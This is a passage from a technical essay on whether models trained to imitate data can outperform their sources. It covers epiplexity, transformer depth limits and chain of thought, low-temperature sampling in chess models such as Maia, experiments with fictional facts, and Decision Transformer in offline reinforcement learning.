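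Nobody can search through all programs, so the team estimates epiplexity from the training of neural networks. Counting the bits needed to store a network's parameters would overstate what it has learned, because a huge network trained on a few examples has barely changed. The simpler estimate takes the loss on each item when the model first sees it, subtracts the final model's loss on that item, and adds up the differences over training. This sum is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 4 over a million tokens, the estimate is 3 million bits. If the loss never falls, or falls to its final value almost at once, the estimate is close to zero.

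The area is only a rough guide to the length of the program. It is the difference between two code lengths that could each be too high, so it may not be an upper bound. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes in full a stricter method that uses two networks. The student generates candidate samples for its next training step, and a teacher trained on real data selects among them. Anyone who has the student's starting parameters and the list of selections can repeat the training and recover the student exactly. The list is short because each selection takes few bits to encode when the networks nearly agree.

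Finzi and colleagues found that the area under the curve was usually several times larger than the stricter estimate, although the two ranked datasets similarly. The stricter method also has weaknesses. It describes the student, not the teacher, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it counts information the student learned early and later forgot. They also found that larger models needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, so parameter count is a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

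By these estimates, text has more learnable structure than images do. In tests with billions of tokens, Finzi and colleagues found that more than 99% of the information in a set of small images was unpredictable detail. They also combined the area estimate with a published scaling law to derive a formula for the amount of learnable structure as computation grows without limit. With their constants for text, the formula gives about 90 billion bits (11 gigabytes) for a trillion tokens. Ten times as much text would raise the figure about fivefold. These numbers are rough because the area estimate is rough. They also depend on the training recipe behind the scaling law, and Kim and colleagues' work suggests that this recipe is far from the best possible one for a fixed dataset.

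### Learning more than the generator contains

The best predictor of a dataset can be a longer program than the one that generated it. Finzi and colleagues present this as a paradox, because with unlimited computation the generator would be a perfect model of its own output. They use Sutskever's example of a detective story, whose author can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, while a reader has to work out the murderer from the clues.

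The team calls this kind of inference induction, and tests it by hiding part of the input that produced the data. In the harder version, the generator draws a random row of 32 cells and runs Rule 30 on it for four steps. The model sees the starting row without its first h cells, where h ranges from 0 to 5, and has to predict the result. With h cells hidden, 2^h starting rows are possible, so the lowest possible loss on the whole result is h bits.

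The trained models reached this minimum in every case, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h. One would expect this growth from a method that runs every possible starting row forward and discards those that conflict with the cells revealed so far. The estimated epiplexity also grew with h. The generator ran the rule forward once and deleted some cells, without working out any hidden values.

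The easier version uses Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it. The generator creates a random table of these probabilities for eight symbols and draws a sequence of 512 symbols from it. The model sees the table with the entries for h symbols removed. It only has to look up each probability if the table is complete, but if the table is empty, it has to estimate the probabilities by counting which symbols have followed which. When only some of the entries are missing, the best predictor does both. In these cases, the final losses matched the theoretical minimum for a combination of the two methods, and the models learned to look probabilities up before they learned to estimate them. Estimated epiplexity was also higher than with a complete or an empty table.

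These results refute the idea that a model can learn only the procedures used to make its data, but they are weaker evidence about how much extra structure there is to learn. With five hidden cells, an ordinary program could try all 32 starting rows in about 4,000 cell updates, whereas a transformer of the size used here performs millions of operations for each token. The program would take a few lines, and its length would hardly depend on the number of hidden cells. By the formal definition, epiplexity should therefore barely increase from one hidden cell to five. The rise in the estimates reflects what a transformer learns during training. Finzi and colleagues list the fixed architecture among their sources of error, but they don't expect it to change clear trends and give this experiment as an example. Because such a short program could do the task, the fixed architecture may well change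 the trend in this experiment.

Emergence can also increase the amount of structure there is to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, simple rules produce stable blocks, oscillators and "gliders" that move across the grid. An observer with enough computing time can predict the grid by running the rules. An observer with less time can still predict a good deal by learning to recognise the patterns and what happens when they collide, but it has more to learn, because a catalogue of patterns is much longer than the rules.

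To test this, the team trained transformers of many sizes to predict the state of a Rule 54 row after 64 steps. Some predicted the final state directly, and others predicted intermediate states first. As computation increased, the direct models improved and their estimated epiplexity rose. Beyond a certain amount of computation, models that predicted 16 states, one for every four steps, suddenly gave the shortest total description, and the epiplexity of the best model dropped. Models that predicted two, four or eight states had no advantage over the direct ones.

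Finzi and colleagues think the direct models learned a growing collection of patterns, while the step-by-step models learned the rule. The measured losses and description lengths fit this account but do not establish what the networks learned. The step-by-step models trained on intermediate states, which a dataset of first and last states would not contain. The team accounted for these extra targets, so the comparison is a fair test of description length, but it does not show that a model given only the first and last states would discover the rule.

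Finzi and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that there is no fixed limit on how much longer the best predictor can be than the generator. They do prove, assuming one-way functions exist, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length. For a million bits that logarithm is only about 20, far below the epiplexity estimated for natural data.

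Mathematics may be a better example than cellular automata. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, which explains the paper, considers all the theorems that Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, would accept. A short program can generate them by trying every possible string and keeping the ones Lean accepts. That would take too long when time is limited, so a good predictor would need a large stock of reusable mathematical ideas. This extra structure would include much of what people mean by mathematical skill.

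### Whether more structure means more skill

Epiplexity measures how much a model has learned, but not whether the model can use that knowledge for a given task. Finzi and colleagues tested how the two are related using chess games written in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which can be worked out by applying the moves in order. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to predict moves that led to it. The position-first format had higher loss and higher epiplexity.

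The team then trained models from both groups on two further tasks, with 50,000 examples for each. Both groups were equally accurate on chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move. The models that had learned from positions first were significantly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. The same games therefore produced a better model when presented in the order with the higher loss, though only on one of the two tasks. Both formats came from games by the same human players, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could outplay them.

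Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks as "largely untested". They trained separate models with 124 million parameters on five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between the text's estimated epiplexity and the average score on seven language tests. With only five points, this is on the border of statistical significance. When they used epiplexity to choose which kinds of text to train on, models with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 43.3% accuracy on ten tests, compared with 42.8% for the best existing method and 42.2% with no selection. The improvement is small, and some of the researchers also helped propose epiplexity.

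Another of their experiments bears on the data-processing inequality. They rewarded GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for generating text with high epiplexity, then trained a second copy of GPT-2 on the output, with no new human text. After the usual extra training on each test, the second copy averaged 76.7 on a set of language tasks, compared with 73.9 for the original. Its predictions of ordinary web text had nevertheless become slightly worse, by about 0.15 bits per token.

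Most of this gain did not depend on epiplexity. Text from an unmodified GPT-2 raised the average to 76.0, and Su and colleagues call the differences between the generating methods small compared with the variation between runs. When both networks started from random parameters, the procedure produced no gain. This fits the view that computation can make knowledge already in a model more usable without adding facts about the world.

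*Compositional Objectives* (2026), a study from outside the original group, reaches a more cautious conclusion. It uses an approximation of epiplexity as a training goal and finds that the structure extracted under such a criterion is not necessarily useful. For example, anything a model learned about the habits of mediocre chess players would count as structure, whether or not it was useful.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

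The limits discussed so far apply to any predictor with a given amount of time. A transformer is also limited by its design. It processes all its input tokens at once through a fixed number of layers, then gives probabilities for the next token. The number of layers limits how many operations it can do in sequence, and that number is the same for long and short questions.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer whose internal numbers have a precision that grows with the logarithm of the input's length can compute in a single pass only what a constant-depth threshold circuit can compute. A threshold circuit is a network of simple units that each check whether enough of their inputs are switched on. Constant depth means that the number of successive stages stays the same however long the input is.

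Tracking shuffled cups is one problem that seems to need more. Five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, and a text lists a series of shuffles. If the first shuffle swaps the two leftmost cups, the order becomes B A C D E. If the second moves the leftmost cup to the far right, it becomes A C D E B. The task is to find the order after 1,000 shuffles, which mathematically means computing the product of 1,000 permutations.

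To find the order of five objects after 1,000 shuffles, a person would keep track of the order and update it 1,000 times. A parallel method can be faster. It combines neighbouring shuffles into 500 pairs, combines those into 250, and finishes after ten rounds. But a million shuffles take 20 rounds, so a network with a fixed number of layers eventually has too few. Another method might need only a fixed number of layers, but David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in a class called NC1. Most researchers believe that threshold circuits of constant depth cannot solve every problem in this class, though nobody has proved it.

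The shuffles completely determine the final order, so the entropy of the answer given the shuffles is zero. A model that fails to compute the final order and gives all 120 possible orders equal probability has a loss of 6.9 bits, all of it approximation error. More examples of the same kind would not remove this error on long enough chains of shuffles, although a deeper model could handle longer chains than a shallow one.

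Writing out intermediate steps removes the obstacle. If the model writes the order of the cups after each shuffle, it only has to apply one shuffle to the order it has just written, which a shallow network can do. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, with mild changes to the standard architecture, transformers can solve problems of this kind if the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the input. Letting the number of steps grow only logarithmically adds little. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

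These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them. What a model learns also depends on whether its data include the intermediate steps. If every record of the cups gives only the shuffles and the final order, training never directly rewards the model for writing the orders in between. The model might still learn to write out steps from other texts, and the right prompt could then get it to do so here. Intermediate steps don't help with a secure pseudorandom generator, because a polynomial number of steps still takes only polynomial time, which is not enough to break the generator.

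## Experiments where the skill of the data's authors is known

To find out whether a model has outdone its demonstrators, researchers need to know how good each demonstrator was. They also need a way to score answers that doesn't depend on the demonstrators' opinions, and many tests of AI lack one. Cunningham (2023) points out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that most tests of image recognition take people's labels as the correct answers, so a model that recognised something the labellers had missed would lose marks for it. Chess avoids this problem because games have winners, and ratings measure each player's strength. Researchers can also invent a world of facts and decide how much of it each simulated author knows.

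### How low-temperature sampling acts as a vote

Zhang and colleagues prove that proportional sampling never produces transcendence. In their setup, each question goes at random to one of k demonstrators, f₁ to f_k. R(f) is the average score of f on a set of test questions, and a model f̂ transcends its demonstrators if R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ).

An ideal learner gives each answer its average probability across the demonstrators, so under proportional sampling

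R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ),

because an average cannot exceed its largest member. Low-temperature sampling can escape this limit.

The temperature, τ, controls sampling. The usual procedure raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most probable answer approaches one. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula in their proofs, but it has the same limit.

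Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a certain chess position, and the other 60% split evenly among six different errors. A model that has learned these proportions always plays the best move when sampled near zero temperature. In a second position, 40% of players again find the best move, but 45% fall into a trap, and the remaining 15% split evenly among three other errors. The model always falls into the trap at the same temperature.

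| Temperature | Scattered errors: best move | Trap: best move | Trap: falls in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 43% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 38% | 62% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 24% | 76% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In the second position, a slightly lower temperature helps a little because it removes the rare errors first. Lowering it further makes the model worse than a typical player.

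Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, although the winning move only needs more votes than any other move. The vote counts the moves that people played, not each person's favourite. Suppose two players each find the right move 40% of the time. The rest of the time, each player repeats a single error, which is different from the other player's. Averaged over the two players, the right move has a probability of 40% and each error has 30%, so the right move wins even though it is neither player's favourite.

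In any one position, a model that picks the best move only matches the players who also found it. To outdo every player overall, it needs players who are right in different positions or who make random mistakes. Suppose ten players each play perfectly in their own tenth of all positions and choose at random among 20 legal moves everywhere else. Each player finds the best move 14.5% of the time overall. In every position, the best move has an average probability of 14.5% and every other move has 4.5%, so near zero temperature the model plays perfectly. A model can also outdo a single player who usually finds the best move but sometimes picks a move at random. Zhang and colleagues prove both results, and show more generally that sufficiently low temperatures produce transcendence exactly when always choosing the most probable answer would beat the best demonstrator.

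### Chess models trained on weaker players

Chess researchers saw a model outplay the people it learned from before this effect had a name. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes Maia, a set of neural networks trained to predict human moves. Each network learned from players in a narrow band of ratings, with the lowest band starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900. The networks matched between 46% and 52% of human moves, more than strong chess engines did. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that the network for the lowest band reached a rating of 1487 in fast games on Lichess, a free chess website. A player with that rating can expect to score about 90% against an opponent rated 1100.

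Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that every version of Maia played above the ratings of the players whose games it learned from. *Introducing Maia* compares playing the weakest version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation directly. They took about a billion games played on Lichess in 2023 and trained models with 50 million parameters on those of players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 or up to 1500. The models read each game as text, one character at a time, without being shown the board or told the rules. The team rated each model from 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, and a model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

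The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

To find where the improvement came from, the team also analyzed 100 games by the model capped at 1000. They used Stockfish to estimate the model's chance of winning after each move it made and after the moves it might have made at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature raised the average estimate from 37.8% to 40.0%, and raised how often the model chose Stockfish's preferred move from 22.6% to 29.6%. Much of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

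### Why the third model did not exceed its cap

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the games capped at 1500 contained too little variety. They think a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that more than random mistakes separates a 1500-rated player from a 2000-rated one. If so, the errors of 1500-rated players would be more like the trap, with many players misunderstanding the same positions.

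To measure variety, the researchers calculated the entropy of the moves that people chose in each common position. As they expected, the average was highest for the games with ratings capped at 1000 and lowest for those capped at 1500. But most positions in the middle of a game occur only once in the data, so the measurement covers mainly openings and endgames. Less variety also doesn't mean more shared mistakes, since there is no variety when every player finds the best move.

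Another possible explanation is the range of skill in the data. The games capped at 1500 also included weaker players, so the model had to improve on the average of a wide range to beat the best players. Each version of Maia was trained on a narrow band of ratings, and even the strongest was rated above its band on Lichess. The model itself may also have been the limit. Two models with different caps reached about the same rating, as would be expected if a network of this size, trained on moves as text, could reach only about 1500. Training a larger network on the same games would help to distinguish a limit of the data from a limit of the model.

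The models' ratings are somewhat uncertain because they came from games against programs, while the caps came from games between people. A network that Google DeepMind trained to imitate Stockfish had a Lichess rating of 2895 against humans but 2299 against programs. If the same difference applied to Zhang and colleagues' models, they would have higher ratings against humans than reported. But nobody has shown that the difference is the same at lower levels.

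The team also tested several language models with up to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lowering the temperature improved their answers. This suggests that some of the models' errors were random, but it doesn't show transcendence, because nobody scored the people who wrote the training text on the same questions.

### Random errors and shared errors

More recent studies of robots have found similar improvements over the demonstrator. In *OneDemo* (2026), a program generated demonstrations for nine simulated tasks and succeeded in 98.4% of attempts on average. A network trained to copy the demonstrations succeeded in 99.6% and did at least as well as the program on every task. The network apparently copied only successful demonstrations, so using the simulator to filter out failed attempts may have contributed to the gain. The program's high success rate also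 left little room for improvement.

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) lowered the quality of its demonstrations by removing the better ones. On a simple task in which a cart balances a pole, two learning methods still beat the best of those that remained. Results on harder tasks were mixed. Both methods let the learner practise in the simulation, so the results are weaker evidence about what imitation of a fixed dataset can achieve.

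Neither result shows that imitation can overcome errors that many demonstrators share. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) distinguishes these structured errors from random ones and notes that earlier methods for noisy demonstrations often assume that most of the dataset comes from experts. Its own method handles demonstrators of different skill without expertise labels, but it needs one answer from an expert to resolve an ambiguity in the demonstrations.

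The position with the trap has the same ambiguity. The records show that 45% of players chose one move and 40% another, but those percentages alone don't show which move is better. A vote favours the more popular move, whatever the results of the games. If the records include those results, a learner could check which move led to more wins. The next section covers methods that use this information.

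### A student that cannot search

A model can also fall short of a demonstrator who works in a way the model can't copy. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) used a single teacher, the very strong chess program Stockfish. Stockfish relies on search, which means it looks ahead through many possible continuations before it chooses a move. The team asked how much of this ability a transformer could learn if it had to judge each position in a single pass.

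"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" trained transformers to predict Stockfish's estimates of the winning chance after a move. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This gave 15.3 billion pairs of moves and estimated winning chances, which would take one copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce. To play, a transformer estimated the winning chance after each legal move and chose the move with the highest estimate.

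The largest student, with 270 million parameters, reached grandmaster level against people in fast games and solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, so memory cannot explain this score. The training positions came from ordinary human games, but Stockfish supplied the judgements the student learned, so its strength against people is not transcendence. Stockfish solved 99.8% of the puzzles with the same 50 milliseconds per move.

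In a tournament between programs, the student was rated 2299 and its teacher 2711. With a gap of 412 points, the weaker player is expected to score about one point in every twelve games. In the same tournament, AlphaZero was rated 478 points higher with search than when it used only its network for evaluating positions. Search added 440 points for Leela Chess Zero, a similar program developed by volunteers. The gap between student and teacher is therefore about what a strong program would be expected to lose without search.

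Search probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Leela Chess Zero's evaluation network scored 2418 without search, more than Ruoss and colleagues' student. It received the history of the game, while the student received little beyond the current position, and it learned through self-play and reinforcement learning instead of from Stockfish's evaluations. A better network or better training might therefore narrow the gap without search. The student also needed help to finish games it was winning easily. When both it and Stockfish rated the student's five best moves as almost certain to win, Stockfish chose between them.

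Ruoss and colleagues also varied the amount of data and the size of the network. With 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, learning details of the training positions that didn't apply to new ones. With 100,000 games this problem disappeared, and accuracy rose with more data at every network size they tried. On the full dataset, increasing the network from 9 million to 270 million parameters raised its tournament rating from 2025 to 2299. Among networks with the same number of parameters, those with 16 layers solved more puzzles than those with 8 or 32. The team could not tell whether further scaling would close the gap to Stockfish.

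The researchers consider it unlikely that a student trained on Stockfish's evaluations would significantly outperform Stockfish. According to the theory of voting, the student could improve slightly on Stockfish if some of Stockfish's errors are random, for example because it ran out of time at an unlucky point. But the evaluations all come from one program, so they vary much less than the choices of thousands of weak players. Any gain from averaging was also too small to make up for what the student failed to learn.

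Strong human chess players calculate ahead. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) tested Allie, a model trained to predict human moves. When Allie always chose its most probable move, it was considerably stronger than players rated below 2100 but lost 75% of its games to players rated above 2400. With an added search that used more computation on some positions than others, Allie played close to its opponents' level across a wide range of ratings, with an average gap of 49 rating points.

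Allie's results fit the commenter titotal's expectation that a model trained on human games would lose to an engine built to win. A vote helps most when the players are weak, because their blunders are easy to outvote. When the players are strong, the best move often depends on calculation that differs from position to position, and copying the move does not reproduce the calculation. The recorded moves still contain evidence of that calculation, so a larger model might learn more of it, but the experiments don't show how much more.

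### Authors who know different things

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* describes experiments with invented facts, which let the researchers control exactly what each author knew. They built a network of about 25,000 fictional people, places and things, connected by 54,500 facts. Each simulated author, or "expert", believed some of the facts and false versions of the others. The researchers trained a language model on short paragraphs the experts wrote about their beliefs. The model had already trained on ordinary text, but it could not have known the facts because the names were new.

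The first experiment tested denoising, in which uncorrelated errors cancel out. All experts were equally likely to write about any subject, and each knew a random 20% of the facts. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the correct answer while the other 80 gave various wrong ones, so the correct answer was usually the most common.

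If all 80 authors had held the same false belief, the model would have learned it. The second experiment therefore tested selection, in which the model benefits because experts write more about the subjects they know. Suppose a lawyer scores 90 on legal questions and 50 on cryptography questions, and a cryptographer has the opposite scores, so each averages 70. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the model's expected score on each subject is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82, even when it samples in proportion to the learned probabilities. If they write equally about both subjects, the expected score is 70, and if each writes 80% of the text on the other's subject, it is 58.

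For two experts a and b, the researchers prove that transcendence of this kind requires

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0.

Here r is an expert's expected score on a question, g is the probability that the expert wrote the text about it, and E is the average over the test questions. The better expert on a question must therefore tend to be the one who wrote about it. This condition isn't sufficient, because if one expert is better at everything, mixing in the other's answers can only lower the score.

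The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how closely the experts kept to the areas they knew. At the strictest setting, an expert's chance of writing down a fact equalled their accuracy in that area. At the loosest, an expert still wrote down one fact in five from an area they knew nothing about. With enough experts, the model was almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. It was more accurate when the experts kept more closely to the areas they knew.

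Cunningham suggests that the people who write most about conspiracy theories and pseudoscience may be the least accurate. A model trained on their writing could then do worse than the average person. How much a model benefits from writers choosing their own subjects therefore depends on who writes about each subject. A dataset can contain expert knowledge of a subject without making the expert answer the most probable one.

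### Answers that no single author knew

Even with denoising and selection, the model still repeats answers that at least some demonstrators gave. Cunningham makes this clear by separating several meanings of "superhuman". In the strong sense, a model's average error is smaller than the best individual human's, which is close to Zhang and colleagues' definition of transcendence. In the super-strong sense, its error is smaller than the best human's on every question. A model that answers legal questions like a lawyer and medical questions like a doctor could be superhuman in the strong sense but not the super-strong sense.

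Cunningham gives a small mathematical model of how a learner could meet the second standard by combining observations. The model is like a machine with three switches. Each switch adds a fixed amount to a reading when up and subtracts the same amount when down. Ann sees a reading of 8 with all the switches up and 4 with only the second down. Bob also sees the 8, and a reading of 6 with only the third down. Neither has seen the reading with both the second and third down.

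Ann knows that the second switch is worth 2, because turning it down lowered the reading by 4. She also knows that the first and third switches are worth 6 together, but not their separate values. If she assumes 3 each, she predicts 3 − 2 − 3 = −2. Bob knows that the third switch is worth 1 and the other two are worth 7 together. If he also assumes an even split, he predicts 3.5 − 3.5 − 1 = −1. A learner that has both sets of observations can find all three values (5, 2 and 1) and correctly predict 5 − 2 − 1 = 2.

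The result depends on what Ann and Bob write down. If each of them instead recorded a best guess for every possible setting of the switches, Cunningham conjectures that a learner would predict the average of their beliefs, which in this example is −1.5 for the new setting. It would also do worse on the old settings. For example, with only the second switch down, where Ann saw a 4, it would predict 2.5. Ann and Bob know the same things in both cases, but a learner given only their guesses lacks the observations it would need to correct them.

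The correct prediction also requires assuming that the switches act independently. If the second and third switches interfered with each other, the same three readings would be compatible with a different answer. Combining observations works when the learner's prior matches how the world is structured.

The third experiment in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* tested whether a language model combines facts known to different experts, which the researchers call generalisation. For example, one expert might know who wrote a certain film and another might know which award that writer won, but no expert knows both. The model is asked which award the film's writer won. To teach it this type of question, the researchers included 80,000 examples in which one expert knew both facts. The model, a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, learned nearly all the individual facts.

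The model answered 34% of the new questions correctly. Always guessing the most common answer of the right type would score 20%, so the model combined facts, but not reliably. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-fact examples. Rewriting the paragraphs in more varied language raised accuracy to 37%, but larger models brought little improvement in early tests.

The researchers had argued that storing 54,500 single facts and a rule for combining them should take less room than memorising 80,000 separate answers, unless the rule is very complicated. A learner that always preferred the simplest solution would therefore learn the rule and could use it to answer the new questions. The model's low score suggests that ordinary training often finds another solution. The data contained all the necessary facts and the model could recall them one at a time, so most of the shortfall came from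 the learner.

Writing out the reasoning helped much more. When the examples named the film's writer before giving the award, and the model could do the same in its answers, its accuracy on the new questions rose to over 60%. Each step then needed only a single fact that at least one expert had written down. The researchers describe this as turning a generalisation problem into a selection problem. As with the shuffled cups, intermediate steps let the model solve a problem it handled badly in a single pass.

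These tests don't cover everything people mean by surpassing human ability. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* explicitly leaves out the discovery of new skills. Zhang and colleagues also warn that removing errors from demonstrations is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. In the test with two facts, the answers were new, but the training examples showed how to combine the facts.

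Two other mechanisms in Cunningham's essay come closer to discovery. One is a better prior. A model trained on astronomical records might learn a cycle that no astronomer had noticed, because its assumptions suit the data better than theirs do. It might still answer as an astronomer would if asked where Venus will be on a given date, but if the prompt were the start of an observation record for that date, the most probable continuation could follow the cycle. Cunningham had no clear example of a language model doing this, but he noted that simple statistical formulas had outperformed experts at some clinical judgements since the 1950s.

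The other mechanism uses tacit knowledge, which people can apply without being able to explain. Many people can recognise a persuasive speech but can't write one. A model that learned to predict their judgements could search through many speeches for the one they would rate highest. The judgements would come from a fixed dataset, but the search could find a speech that none of the judges could have written. This would depend on the predictions staying accurate for speeches unlike any that people had rated.

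## Learning from recorded trajectories with rewards

When records include results, such as the winner of each chess game, a learner can judge actions by their outcomes instead of by how often the demonstrators chose them. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning. The learner receives a fixed log of states (the situations that arose), actions (what the demonstrators did) and rewards (numbers that score what followed), and it can't try actions itself. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. The learner aims to find a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, with the highest possible average return.

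The essay by janus cites a system from this field, Decision Transformer, as a counterexample to the best-demonstrator view. According to janus, the system reached the state of the art despite learning from random trajectories.

### A path that nobody recorded

Stitching means combining parts of different trajectories into a new one. Suppose a log contains 100 trips from A through B to C and 100 trips from D through B to E. The road from A to B gives a reward of 5, the road from B to E gives 10, and the other roads give nothing. Each trip from A therefore earned 5, and each trip from D earned 10. No recorded trip went from A through B to E, but the log includes both roads and their rewards, which add up to 15, more than any recorded trip earned.

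The inference assumes that what happens at B doesn't depend on how the traveller got there. If the road to E were open only to people with a pass sold at D, the log would look the same and the stitched path would fail. Including in the state whether the traveller has a pass would remove the problem, but whoever kept the log may not have known it mattered.

Dynamic programming finds the path by working backwards. From B, the better road pays 10, so being at B is worth 10. The road from A pays 5 and leads to B, so being at A is worth 15. In symbols,

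Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + max Q(s′, a′),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The method needs records of the individual steps, but it doesn't need a whole trajectory with a return of 15. Temporal-difference learning applies the same kind of update to one recorded step at a time.

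### Decision Transformer

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid dynamic programming by treating a trajectory like text. They wrote each step as three tokens: the sum of the rewards still to come, the state and the action. The sum is available for every step because the log contains the rest of the trajectory. They then trained a transformer to predict the actions. To run the model, the user gives it a desired return, lets it choose actions, and subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives. This resembles Tom Shlomi's suggestion of starting a chess record with the statement that White wins.

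Two of the team's experiments used random data. In one, the model learned from 1,000 random walks of ten steps each on a network of 20 points. The walker lost one point per step until it reached the goal, so the shortest path had the highest return. The model predicted returns as well as actions, and the team multiplied its probability for a path of k steps by a weight proportional to (11 − k)^10. This gave a three-step path 110 times the weight of a six-step path. The model's paths were much shorter than the random walks and close to the shortest possible. Of the paths it generated, 15.8% combined segments of different walks. In other cases, a walk already contained the shortest path as a segment, and the model only had to reproduce it.

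The other experiment was a game in which the player has to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and reach a door in a third. Random play succeeded 3.1% of the time. After learning from 10,000 random games, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, but a model that only copied the successful games succeeded 95.1% of the time. Decision Transformer did far better than its demonstrator, a program acting at random, so it meets Zhang and colleagues' definition of transcendence. It did no better than the best trajectories, because some of the random games had already succeeded.

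Decision Transformer's benchmark results came from other data. For four Atari games, the data was a sample of 500,000 steps from an earlier program's training history. Decision Transformer scored higher than conservative Q-learning, a leading method based on temporal-difference learning, on Breakout and Seaquest. It scored slightly lower on Pong and much lower on Qbert, with 15 against 104, where 100 is a professional player's score. For three simulated robots, the data came from a partly trained controller, its training history, or a mixture of its runs and an expert's. Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on these tasks, compared with 63.9 for conservative Q-learning and 46.4 for plain imitation, where 100 is an expert's score.

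janus's summary therefore merges separate experiments. Decision Transformer did learn good behaviour from random trajectories in two small tasks, and it did match or beat leading methods on most benchmarks, but the benchmark data came from programs that had been learning to do the tasks.

Much of Decision Transformer's success with the robots also seems to have come from recognising good trajectories. On the logs without an expert's runs, and with a fourth robot task included, it averaged 56.1, while copying only the best tenth of the data averaged 56.7. On the Atari games, where the team used only 1% of the earlier program's training history, copying the best tenth did far worse than Decision Transformer, which suggests that the model also learned something useful from the poorer trajectories. The clearest sign that it could go beyond the record came from Seaquest, where Chen and colleagues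 report that it could sometimes respond to a request for a higher return than any in the log. Its score was still only 2.5% of a professional player's.

### When asking for a high return misleads

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what this method needs. Actions must have nearly predictable results, the log must contain the requested return, and the user must know which return to request. Given unlimited data and a model class that can represent any policy, the average return then falls short of the request by at most

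ε (1/α + 2) H²,

where ε is the chance that a step turns out differently from usual, α is the share of trajectories from that starting point with the requested return, and H is the number of steps. If ε is zero, so is the shortfall. But suppose a task has ten steps that can each earn up to one point, and one step in a thousand goes differently. If a tenth of the trajectories earned the requested return, the bound is 1.2 points. If only a hundredth did, it is 10.2 points, more than anyone can earn, so it guarantees nothing.

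The weakness is that a high return can come from luck. For example, a model might have to choose between a certain return of 0.99 and a lottery ticket that pays 1 with a probability of 1%. Only lottery winners received 1, so a model asked for a return of 1 always buys the ticket and earns 0.01 on average. Asking for 0.99 works here, but in other cases no request does. Suppose a good action returns 1 in 99% of cases and a bad one returns 1 in 1% of cases, but the demonstrators chose the bad action 99% of the time. Half of the recorded successes then came from each action, so a model asked for success chooses the bad action half the time. A learner that compared average returns would always choose the good one. A chess model prompted with a White win has the same problem, because White sometimes won only because Black blundered.

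High returns can also be too rare to learn from, even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task of H steps in which the model favours the better first move only when asked for a return that appears in fewer than one in 10^(H/2) trajectories. For 20 steps, that is fewer than one in ten billion. Dynamic programming avoids this problem because the log only has to cover the individual steps.

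### Whether sequence models can stitch

In the example with the five places, no record matches a request for a return of 15 from A. After the first road gives a reward of 5, the remaining target is 10. A model that uses only the current place and the remaining target can match them to the travellers who collected 10 from B, all of whom went on to E. Decision Transformer also uses the route so far, and everyone who reached B from A went on to C. No record combines that route with a remaining return of 10, so the log doesn't determine what Decision Transformer will do.

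| Learner starting at A | Road taken from B | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, current place only | C or E equally often | 10 |
| Imitation, with the route so far | always C | 5 |
| Request for 15, current place only | E | 15 |
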